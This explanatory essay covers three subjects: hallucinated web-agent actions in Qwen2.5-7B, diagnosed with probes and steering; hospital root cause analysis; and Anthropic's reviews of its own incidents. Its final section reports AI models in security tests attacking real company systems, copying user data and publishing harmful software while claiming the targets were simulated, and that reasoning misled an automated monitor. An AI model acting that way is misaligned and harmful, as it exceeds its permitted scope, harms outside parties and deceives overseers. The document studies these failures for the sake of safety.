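The agent was the small language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its tasks came from Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). At each step, software listed the actions available on the page, and the prompt told the model in capital letters not to output any other action. The model wrote a one-sentence thought and then an action, which included a *selector*, text that identifies one element of the page. Aghzal and colleagues called an action hallucinated, or invented, if it wasn't in the list. Of the 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, 32.6% were invented.

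One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model tried to type into a search field that wasn't among the available actions. It could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top of the page, which opens the inventory.

A plausible explanation for this case is that the model followed a generic plan for shopping websites and ignored what the page offered. To check whether this happened in other cases, the researchers translated the activity in the model's middle and late layers into the words it made most likely. Before invented actions, the late layers settled on words like "Search", "Find" and "Explore". In one layer, the most likely word was often the Chinese word for "search", before later layers switched to English. Before valid actions, the late layers settled on text from the page. This describes the failure well, but it doesn't explain why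 the model follows a generic plan on some pages and uses what the page offers on others.

The failure isn't specific to Qwen. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) found that when gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote out whole actions, 34.0% were invalid. When it picked actions by number from a list, 2.0% were invalid, but it tended to choose arbitrarily when uncertain.

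Developers can also block the failure without understanding it. Software that has the list of page elements can check each action against it and reject any that uses an invented element. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar check that rejects any call to a tool that doesn't exist. The agent still needs a good action to take instead.

### Predicting the failure

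A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. For this failure, the probe estimates

P(invented) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Aghzal and colleagues trained probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other episodes. They did this for each of the model's 28 layers at three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector entry in the model's answer, and the start of the selector's text. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 reached an *AUC* of 0.80. Given a random invented action and a random valid one, the probe scores the invented one higher 80% of the time, compared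 with 50% for guessing.

An AUC of 0.80 still allows many false alarms. If the scores for both kinds of action followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the invented actions would also flag about 36% of the valid ones, and nearly half of all flags would be wrong.

Probes can detect similar errors in other models. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on calls to software tools. For most of the models they analysed, probes had an AUC above 0.80 at most layers. Those probes read the activations after the model had written the call, which should make errors easier to detect. Yeats and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

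A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the failure, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that some of this information may be left over from earlier processing and never affect the output. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the model has already committed to an invented action by the end of the prompt. But the prompt also describes the page, and a probe could predict many failures just by detecting pages where they are common. The 300 tasks share 136 websites, so some websites probably appeared in both the training and test episodes. Testing the probe only on websites that weren't in its training episodes would help separate these explanations.

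### Correcting the failure

*Steering* means adding a fixed list of numbers, or *vector*, to a model's activations while it runs. Aghzal and colleagues used the probe's own weights to choose the vector:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*, with *v* = −(*w*/*s*) / ‖*w*/*s*‖.

Here *s* is the usual spread of each activation, and dividing by the length ‖*w*/*s*‖ gives *v* a length of 1. The minus sign makes the vector point towards what the probe classifies as valid, and α sets the strength of the push. The researchers tried five values of α at each of six combinations of layer and position.

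They counted the invented actions that became valid (fixed) and the valid actions that became invented (broken). The table shows the best results at each position and the best result from another method, described below, that changes the strength of particular components.

| Change to the model | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
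| Steering at the start of the selector entry | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering at the start of the selector's text | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Changing particular components | 8.9% | 2.4% |

The 85.4% was measured at a later position than the AUC of 0.80. At the end of the prompt, where the early prediction works, steering fixed fewer than half of the invented actions. At the most effective position, doubling the steering strength α from 40 to 80 fixed none of the invented actions and broke 96.9% of the valid ones.

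In 1,000 actions with the original failure rate, the best steering would fix about 278 of the 326 invented actions and break about 47 of the 674 valid ones. That would leave about 95 invented actions, about half of them caused by the steering. The estimate is rough because, judging by the percentages, the researchers tested only about 41 invented actions and fixed 35.

"Fixed" means only that the new action was in the list. Clicking a link to CarMax's privacy policy would count, although it wouldn't help the agent find a Tesla. Aghzal and colleagues don't report whether steering helped the agent complete more tasks.

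In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered models that had to choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. With Qwen3-8B, steering and a simpler method based on output scores produced almost the same net gain in correct decisions. But when steering moved the model away from its original error, the model chose the right option 73% of the time, compared with 64% for the simpler method. In another model, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions but turned 52 of the 93 correct decisions it acted on into errors.

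In each of three tests, Li and Li also steered in 59 random directions at the same strength, and none did as well as the chosen direction. Aghzal and colleagues give no such comparison, so it is unclear how many invented actions steering in a random direction would have fixed.

### Why steering doesn't settle the cause

Steering is a counterfactual test of an activation pattern. It shows that adding the vector can change the action, but the model may have failed for some reason other than lacking that vector. For example, the vector might make the model more likely to copy text from the list, which would fix many invented actions whatever had caused them. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that steering can affect several features at once or work through an unintended route.

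A test with a slightly different prompt supports this caution. Aghzal and colleagues presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, and asked the model to answer in the new format. The tasks and selectors stayed the same. The best steering vector fixed 58.1% of invented actions instead of 85.4%, while still breaking 7.0% of valid ones. At the weakest setting, the share it fixed fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. The probes also became much less accurate.

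If the vector represented only a tendency to invent page elements, the layout of the list shouldn't matter this much. Some of what the probe learned must be about how valid and invented actions look in JSON. But the vector still fixed more than half of the invented actions in the new format, so it also captures something the two formats share.

Probes can predict errors that steering fails to correct. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along a direction derived from the probes corrected none of the wrong answers. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only accompany the errors, or that steering at one layer and position may be too crude. Trivia also differs from the web agent's task, because the agent can copy a valid action from its prompt,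 whereas steering can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Even when steering works, a better probe doesn't necessarily give a better steering vector. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge hints they had received. Across four kinds of hint, the effect of steering was unrelated to the probes' AUC. In the web agent, too, probes were more accurate at the start of the selector's text than at the end of the prompt, but steering worked about equally well at both.

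### Looking for the responsible parts

Aghzal and colleagues looked for the components that cause the failure. They added noise to individual attention heads and multiplied the output of individual *feed-forward blocks*, the other main part of each layer, by ten. Noise in most heads had little effect on valid actions. Changing some of the blocks made the model produce invalid selectors, but these looked different from the ones it usually invents. One selector became "VA R-1000000000...", whereas the model's usual inventions were more like "Search make, model, or keyword". Damaging a component can therefore produce an invalid action without reproducing the original failure.

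They then tried more than 40 combinations, mostly strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward blocks. The best one tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions. Another combination, which also tripled the output of the heads in layer 27 and changed some other settings, fixed 5.9% of the invented actions but broke 27.6% of the valid ones.

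The researchers conclude that the failure depends on many components working together. The results fit that conclusion, but scaling whole components could miss a small mechanism that depends on the particular information a head moves rather than on how strongly the head acts.

They also tested which part of the prompt affects the failure. In cases where the model wrote "Search", adding noise to the list of actions lowered the probability of that word from about 0.68 to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description hardly changed it. The list clearly affects the failure, but it is much longer than the task description, so adding noise to it disrupted far more text. The test also doesn't identify which property of the list matters, which could be the lack of a search field, the number of items or something else.

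The important part of the prompt also varies from case to case. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same selector earlier in the episode, so it could still recover the selector from its history when the researchers added noise to the list. In the other valid steps, the list was its only source. This evidence comes from successes, but it suggests that any single account of where the model gets its selectors would be wrong for many steps.

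### Why clean comparisons are hard

Researchers who study short sentences can change one name and keep everything else the same, but a web agent's valid and invented actions usually come from different pages, tasks and histories. A difference in activations between the two kinds of action could reflect any of these.

Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by removing the valid action that the model had chosen at the first step and running the model again. This led the model to invent an action in 38% of cases, while in the other 62% it chose another action from the list. Researchers could limit their study to the pairs where the model invented an action, but their explanation might not apply to failures that arise in other ways.

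After the first step, the two runs in each pair were hardly comparable. They chose the same action in 22% to 28% of pairs at each of the next three steps, and by the second step their pages shared about half of their words. The rate of invented actions was 8.5 points lower than in the original runs at the second step, 6.7 points lower at the third and 12.1 points higher at the fourth. These later differences reflect the new pages as well as the missing action. Restarting from a saved state could help in a simulated environment, but researchers can't restore a live website this way.

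### What would count as a common mechanism

Barez and colleagues propose judging an account of a mechanism by whether it identifies the parts that affect the behaviour, covers most of the behaviour, holds up under irrelevant changes, passes causal tests and makes sense to people. For the web agent, strong evidence would be a small set of model components, identified using some websites, that controls most of the inventions on others. Changing those components should turn invented actions into valid ones while breaking few valid ones, and the change should work equally well with JSON and numbered lists. The opposite change should make the model produce the kind of element it normally invents, such as a nonexistent search field, rather than strings of zeros. The account should also explain which pages trigger the failure.

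A general claim about behaviour would need less evidence. To test whether the model invents search fields mainly when a task calls for a search and the page has no search field, someone could remove the search field from the list on some pages and a different element on others, then compare the model's first actions. Aghzal and colleagues removed whichever action the model had chosen, and never removed a different one for comparison.

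Even a successful explanation would have covered one small model and one kind of failure. Aghzal and colleagues argue that agents that write code or control robots present similar difficulties, but they base this on other research. Newer web agents are also much more capable. The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* completed 42.3% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in 2025. Steel.dev's *online mind2web*, a leaderboard for the same tasks, lists a score of 93.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4, although developers use different methods to judge success. These scores don't show how often the newer agents invent page elements, or whether the cause is the same as in Qwen.

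## Root cause analysis in hospitals

Researchers can rerun a web agent with something changed, but hospital staff investigating a patient's death have only the records and the memories of the people involved. They have to use these to explain what happened and decide what to change so that it doesn't happen again.

Hospitals usually investigate an incident through *root cause analysis*, a structured review that traces it back to its underlying causes. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced the method to health care in 1996, according to *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event*. Hospitals have therefore used it for much longer than AI developers have reviewed their own incidents, and researchers have had time to study whether it prevents further harm.

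### How a review works

*Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation* describes four steps:

1. The team collects records and interviews the people involved.
2. It puts the events in order on a chart and marks those that contributed to the harm.
3. It looks for the underlying reasons for those events.
4. It recommends changes.

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, studied reviews at a large teaching hospital in New York State. A typical team had six to eight members, including someone from the quality department and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. It met once or twice, usually interviewed the staff at those meetings, and agreed on the final report by email and phone. The hospital carried out each review within 30 to 60 days of the incident.

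*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a review at another hospital, where a patient had received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed soon afterwards and redid the operation safely. The review found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, and introduced training, better documentation and a poster about double checks.

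A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in a different patient, but this time the surgeon had chosen the lens.

The review may well have explained the first operation correctly. But the new protocol depended on the general claim that the right lens will reach the patient if the surgeon selects it, and the second operation was a counterexample. Relying on the surgeon also gave poor protection against the surgeon's own mistakes. One repeat doesn't prove that the changes were useless, since nobody knows how many wrong lenses there would have been without them.

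### The search for a single cause

Peerally and colleagues object to the name "root cause analysis" because it suggests that an incident has one cause, or very few. Some of the techniques encourage the same idea. In the "five whys", a team asks why the incident happened, then why that cause arose, and so on. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, notes that major health organisations promote the technique, though its popularity isn't based on evidence that it works.

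In the first lens case, a team could ask why the patient got the wrong lens and answer that it was in the room. The team would then ask why it was there, answer that an assistant had brought it, and go on to ask about the assistant. These questions never reach the failed double check. A team that started with the double check would find a different root cause, and both teams' answers could be accurate.

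Other pressures affect which cause a team settles on. Peerally and colleagues point out that hospital reviews have strict deadlines and that local staff usually run them, whereas aviation and other high-risk industries use specialist investigators. Teams may stop at a cause that suits everyone, or leave out causes that the hospital can't fix. A badly designed device, for example, is the supplier's responsibility, but the hospital may respond by telling its nurses to be more careful.

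### What 302 reviews recommended

Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 reviews from 2001 to 2008. Only 106 of them proposed any changes, but those 106 proposed 499 in total.

| Proposed change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Change to a process | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reinforcing an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Change to a policy | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling | 34 | 6.8% |
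| Change to forms or paperwork | 28 | 5.6% |
| Change to the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Change to computer systems | 23 | 4.6% |
| Other | 72 | 14.4% |

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard by design. If they can't, they add a physical barrier, and they rely on warnings only as a last resort. Training, counselling and reinforcing policies, which all depend on people remembering to do better, made up 42% of the hospital teams' proposals. Changes to the physical environment or computer systems made up 9%. After one operation in which a sponge was left inside a patient, the review team concluded that the counting policy was effective and that human error was a factor. It proposed going over the policy again at staff meetings.

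This ranking of remedies is plausible, but it comes largely from other industries. Kellogg and colleagues didn't check which of the 499 changes the hospital made or whether they worked. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out 45% to 70% of the actions their reviews recommend, so some remedies may fail because nobody applies them.

The same kinds of incident also kept happening. Over the eight years, the hospital reviewed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, 13 errors in giving medication and 9 procedures at the wrong site. Kellogg and colleagues attribute the repeats to the quality and type of the proposed solutions.

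They may be right, but a single hospital has too few of these incidents to tell whether its reviews are working. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 objects in eight years is roughly one per 11,000 operations. Suppose the reviews had halved the rate, with 12 cases in the first four years and 6 in the next four. A split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time even if the rate hadn't changed.

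Surveys of staff also don't show how many repeat incidents hospitals prevented. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of England's National Health Service (NHS). In one of them, 60% of the staff who had reported an incident said they had seen similar ones since, which suggests that repeats are common.

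### Judging care by the harm that followed

Reviewers know how the incident ended, which can distort their judgement. *Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. *Outcome bias* leads people to judge a decision by its result instead of by what was reasonable at the time.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested for outcome bias. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia, and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent.

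They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The anaesthetists didn't know the purpose of the study, and each saw only one version of any case, as Cooper explains in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report on a conference of anaesthetists.

When Caplan and colleagues changed the injury from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The share rose by 28 points when they made the opposite change. They found a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs. This counterfactual test of the reviewers shows that the outcome itself changed their ratings.

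The patient suffered some injury in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would judge the same care if it had done no harm. It also doesn't measure hindsight bias directly, because nobody had to say how predictable the injury was.

The results are a problem for any hospital that chooses which incidents to review by how badly they ended. Even if care was equally good before permanent and temporary injuries, reviewers will find more fault with the care before the permanent ones. A hospital that compares the two sets of reviews may then conclude that poor care makes injuries worse.

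A second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Cooper describes another study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same insurance claims. Their agreement about the quality of care was fair to good for permanent injuries but only slight for temporary ones. The better agreement may partly reflect a shared bias, since two reviewers who both tend to fault the care after a bad outcome will agree more often.

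### Pooling reports

Peerally and colleagues want hospitals to analyse incidents together, because a single incident may not reveal a pattern. If one nurse misuses a pump, the hospital may retrain the nurse, but if nurses in 20 hospitals make the same mistake, the manufacturer should probably redesign the pump.

A project that began in 1988 collected reports of anaesthetic incidents from 80 Australian hospitals on a detailed standard form. According to Cooper, staff had given or nearly given the wrong drug in about 90 (6%) of the first 1,500 cases. Most of the wrong drugs came from correctly labelled syringes. Dozens of such cases show that labelling alone doesn't prevent the error, whereas a hospital with only one might have blamed a careless doctor.

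Wrong-drug errors with correctly labelled syringes don't show that labelling is useless, because most syringes may have correct labels. If 95% of syringes were correctly labelled and 80% of the errors involved them, the error rate would still be nearly five times as high for badly labelled syringes. Hospitals have to compare failures with successes to tell whether labelling helps, and the same applies to a model's errors.

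A fair comparison can be hard to arrange. A British enquiry into deaths within 30 days of an operation tried to collect comparable cases by taking each surgeon's first operation of the day. The organisers later realised that many surgeons do their simpler operations first, which made the comparison unfair. By then, the enquiry had also stopped looking for the causes of anaesthetic deaths, because reviewers' judgements varied too much.

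### What one incident can reveal

Even Peerally and colleagues expect incident investigations to remain important. Pooled data include only what somebody thought to record, and investigators who look closely at one case may find something that was left out.

In one of the reviews that Kellogg and colleagues examined, the count of surgical items was wrong after an operation, so staff ordered an X-ray of the patient's abdomen. The image didn't cover the whole abdomen, and nobody spotted the sponge that was still inside. In statistics, the case would count as one more retained sponge. By following it step by step, the team found a gap in the check that was supposed to catch the error. The hospital could then check how many other X-rays taken after a wrong count had the same gap.

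Some harms are also too rare for statistics to be much use, and hospitals can't wait for enough evidence to accumulate every time a patient dies. Cooper describes a Danish trial that compared 20,802 surgical patients with and without a pulse oximeter, a device that monitors oxygen in the blood. The trial was far too small to detect a 25% reduction in the most serious complications, which would have taken about 500,000 patients for heart attacks and at least a million for deaths to which anaesthesia contributed.

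In aviation, one investigation can expose a fault in a whole fleet. In January 2008, a Boeing 777 landed short of the runway at London's Heathrow Airport after both engines failed to produce enough thrust. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch concluded that ice had probably come loose in the fuel system and restricted the flow of fuel at a heat exchanger on each engine. Laboratory tests confirmed that ice could do this. Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, redesigned the heat exchanger, and regulators required airlines to install the new version on other 777s with the same type of engine.

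The investigators could extend their explanation to other aircraft because those aircraft had the same part and engineers could reproduce the blockage. Hospital reviews rarely have either advantage. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* reports concerns that root cause analysis is poorly suited to suicides, for which reviewers seldom find a root cause. Suicides are rare too, but each has its own circumstances, and nobody can test an explanation by repeating the events. A case's rarity is a reason to study it closely, but doesn't make the explanation more likely to be right or to apply to other cases.

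Reviews of single cases may be more useful when a hospital does one for every incident of the same kind. Britain required a root cause analysis of every health care-associated bloodstream infection with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* calls this a cornerstone of a successful national effort. The reviews were only one part of that effort, so it isn't clear how much they contributed. When one hospital tried to copy the approach in 2010, the reviews didn't happen until its infection control specialists took charge of them.

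### Reviewing fewer incidents

Reformers in the United States have mostly tried to improve the review of single incidents. *Rethinking root cause analysis* (2016), from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, passes on recommendations from the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* guidance, whose name stands for "root cause analysis and actions". *RCA2* recommends that teams rank possible remedies by strength and propose at least one that doesn't rely only on weaker measures such as training.

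England has changed which incidents hospitals investigate. Under the old rules, they had to investigate every "serious incident", a category that depended mainly on harm, as *Closing investigations* explains. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, published in 2022, abolished the category. NHS hospitals had to adopt the framework from autumn 2023.

Hospitals now choose how to respond to most incidents. They can investigate one in depth if they don't understand its causes, or look for themes across earlier reviews. If they already understand the causes and are working on them, they can focus on that work instead. They must still investigate deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care.

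NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) justifies the change partly by stating that root cause analysis has consistently failed to deliver the necessary benefits. It cites Peerally and colleagues for this, so the statement isn't independent support for their view. In a September 2025 update, NHS England also dropped the requirement for a full investigation of every "never event", a serious incident that hospitals should be able to prevent.

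The early evidence on whether this works is thin. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from one mental health trust, an NHS organisation that runs hospitals and community services. The comparison included a random sample of 7 of the 28 root cause analyses from the year before the change, and all 7 investigations from a year after it.

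| | Root cause analysis | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in seven reports | 57 | 136 |
| Training, policies and other administrative measures | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |
| Design changes that separate people from the hazard | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Removing or replacing the hazard | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |

The newer investigations involved patients and families more and focused more on the organisation as a whole. But the share of recommendations in the weakest group rose slightly, which could easily be due to chance. The incidents also differed, as all seven newer investigations were of homicides or non-accidental deaths, while the earlier ones included a medication error and an act of aggression.

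The percentages also leave out two changes. The average report had 1.4 recommendations from the two stronger groups before the reform and 2.1 after it, but the trust completed a quarter as many of these investigations. If the seven earlier reports were typical, all 28 would have contained about 40 stronger recommendations, compared with 15 in the later year. Other kinds of review may have made up some of the difference, but the study didn't cover them.

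Many hospitals also lack the skills to look for themes across incidents. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in the NHS, interviewed 18 of its trainers and investigators for *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* (October 2025). They said hospitals were doing fewer investigations and more *after action reviews*, which are structured discussions of what staff expected to happen and what actually happened. One interviewee estimated that nine in ten people who came on HSSIB's courses had no training in analysing such themes. Others said some staff felt they had to leave out findings their organisation couldn't fix quickly, much as Peerally and colleagues had described years earlier.

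These are second-hand impressions, and HSSIB didn't interview hospital staff for the report. Neither HSSIB nor Challinor and colleagues measured whether harm to patients decreased. In January 2026, Couto and Welch wrote in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* that they were still waiting for the results of national evaluations.

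## Two incident reviews at Anthropic

Unlike a hospital, an AI developer can rerun its model from any point in a saved transcript and search millions of other transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic published two major reviews of its failures in 2025 and 2026. The first traced a confusing mix of complaints to three unrelated faults. In the second, Anthropic revised its initial explanation within six weeks, after testing it.

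### Three faults behind one set of complaints

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. They described different symptoms, and according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem first looked like normal variation. On September 17, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a written review that blamed three faults in the systems that run Claude:

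- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%, as Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* also reports.
- From late August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely text probable. An English answer could suddenly contain a Thai or Chinese character, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error.
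- At about the same time, a change to the code that picks each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable word from the candidates.

Anthropic was less exact about how many requests the other two faults affected. In a status notice that Willison (2025) quotes in *9th September 2025*, it said a fault had affected "some" requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between August 26 and September 5. On September 12, it added Claude Opus 3 to its list of affected models in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

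Anthropic's regular tests missed the problems users were reporting. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted word may not change the final answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Averages also make small faults hard to see. Suppose misrouting raised the error rate on a request from 20% to 50%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise by 0.24 percentage points, too little to notice on a test of 1,000 questions, where the standard error is about 1.3 points. But the routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too. Some users therefore got many bad answers in a row and could easily notice the problem, while most were unaffected.

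In the terms used earlier, the misrouted requests were a slice with a possibly large lift and low coverage. But the server defined this slice, and the server isn't visible in the question or the answer. Someone could have read thousands of bad answers and sorted them by topic, length or type of error without finding the slice.

The mixture of faults made the search harder. A routing error on Sonnet 4 can't explain Thai characters from a different model, and a compiler fault that began in late August can't explain complaints from the start of the month. Anyone looking for a single cause would have found cases that each correct explanation didn't cover. Anthropic's engineers saw what looked like random, inconsistent deterioration. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect this to a routine change in how the system distributed requests, although that change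 had sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

The three faults complicate Patterson and colleagues' distinction between systematic and scattered errors. Each fault was systematic and had a single repair, but the errors looked scattered because people examined them together. Sorting the complaints first by model, hardware and date would have separated the faults better than sorting by symptom.

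The users were right that many answers had become worse, but the model itself had not. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes six weeks of conflicting complaints the following spring about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Three unrelated changes to the product had each affected different users at different times, and the underlying model was again unchanged. The faults were new, so the 2025 repairs had not necessarily failed, but the six weeks of complaints suggest that knowing about the earlier mixture of faults did not make the next one quick to diagnose.

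### The July explanation

The second review covered models' behavior during security tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests. On July 30, it reported three incidents across six of those runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

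All the runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
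| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered the systems of a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and copied user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |

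Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model, and alignment is how reliably the model acts as people intend.

The company also noted that the research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop after recognising a real target. It warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but still gave this observation as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism".

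Anthropic revised its account twice. On August 31, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to two problems in the models and to poor operational security, and listed questions the company had yet to answer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, has the fullest evidence. It calls the first problem *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company also regretted its earlier claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

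### A fourth incident and a wider search

The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They recorded a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read one person's private information.

The new case complicated the July explanation. Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but it assumed that the systems it reached belonged to the exercise. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried to end the task, and it tried seven more times later in the run. A fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so.

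Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from its security researchers, many other kinds of tests, training runs, and agents working for other agents. It first used software to find transcripts with signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample for testing its accuracy. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like, and a different kind of incident might be harder to recognise.

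These totals also don't show how likely a model is to attack a real system when it gets the chance. The original six runs were about one in 23,500 of those searched, but most runs probably never put a model in the same position. The six should be compared with runs in which a model could reach the internet and couldn't solve the task as intended. Anthropic doesn't report how many such runs there were, so it had to create more of them.

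### Stated beliefs as evidence

Mythos 5 often wrote that it was in a simulation. If it acted because it believed this, better information about its surroundings should have prevented the attack. Anthropic tested this explanation in several ways.

First, researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions in the original run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In that run, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the remaining 27%. The model could therefore recognise the signs but rarely did during the task.

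That gap probably overstates the bias from the model's commitment to its own plan, because it also includes the effect of a false statement in the prompt. The prompt said there was no internet access, and the separate copies hadn't seen it. A careful person who trusted the prompt would also have judged fewer of the results to be real.

Answers to questions inserted at different points are better evidence that the commitment mattered. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, copies resumed from that point acknowledged possible harm to real systems in up to 88% of their answers. That share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and almost to zero by the time the model published the software, after about 1,400 actions. Meanwhile, signs that the internet was real had accumulated.

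The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers the researchers called private notes. When they asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. At least some of these answers can't be accurate reports of a settled belief.

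Anthropic also examined the model's activations for signs of doubt that it hadn't written down. Patterns associated with words such as "perhaps" were slightly more common where the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text). Anthropic considers this weak evidence, partly because one of its tools for translating activations into words can produce made-up details. None of these tests shows that the model was lying.

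Mythos 5's written reasoning misled an automated monitor as well as people who took it at face value. The monitor, which reads finished transcripts, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The difference apparently came from the model's repeated statement that nothing was real.

### Replays with one thing changed

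To test the causes directly, Anthropic resumed the runs from chosen points, changed part of the transcript, and recorded what the models did next. These are counterfactual tests, but they changed only the model's context because nobody can safely repeat the original events on the real internet.

The researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real, just before the point where it committed to publishing the software. The share of replays in which it mentioned that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The evidence had no clear effect on its actions, and it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before.

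An explicit statement that the next system was live on the public internet had a much greater effect. The model then never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it. The July explanation was therefore partly right, since the model abandoned the original attack when it was certain the system was real, but a serious possibility of real harm was not enough to stop it.

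A reminder of which systems were in scope worked well only while it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that having just taken a series of actions makes the model more likely to continue, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents from July.

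Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence about permission. It already described the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference.

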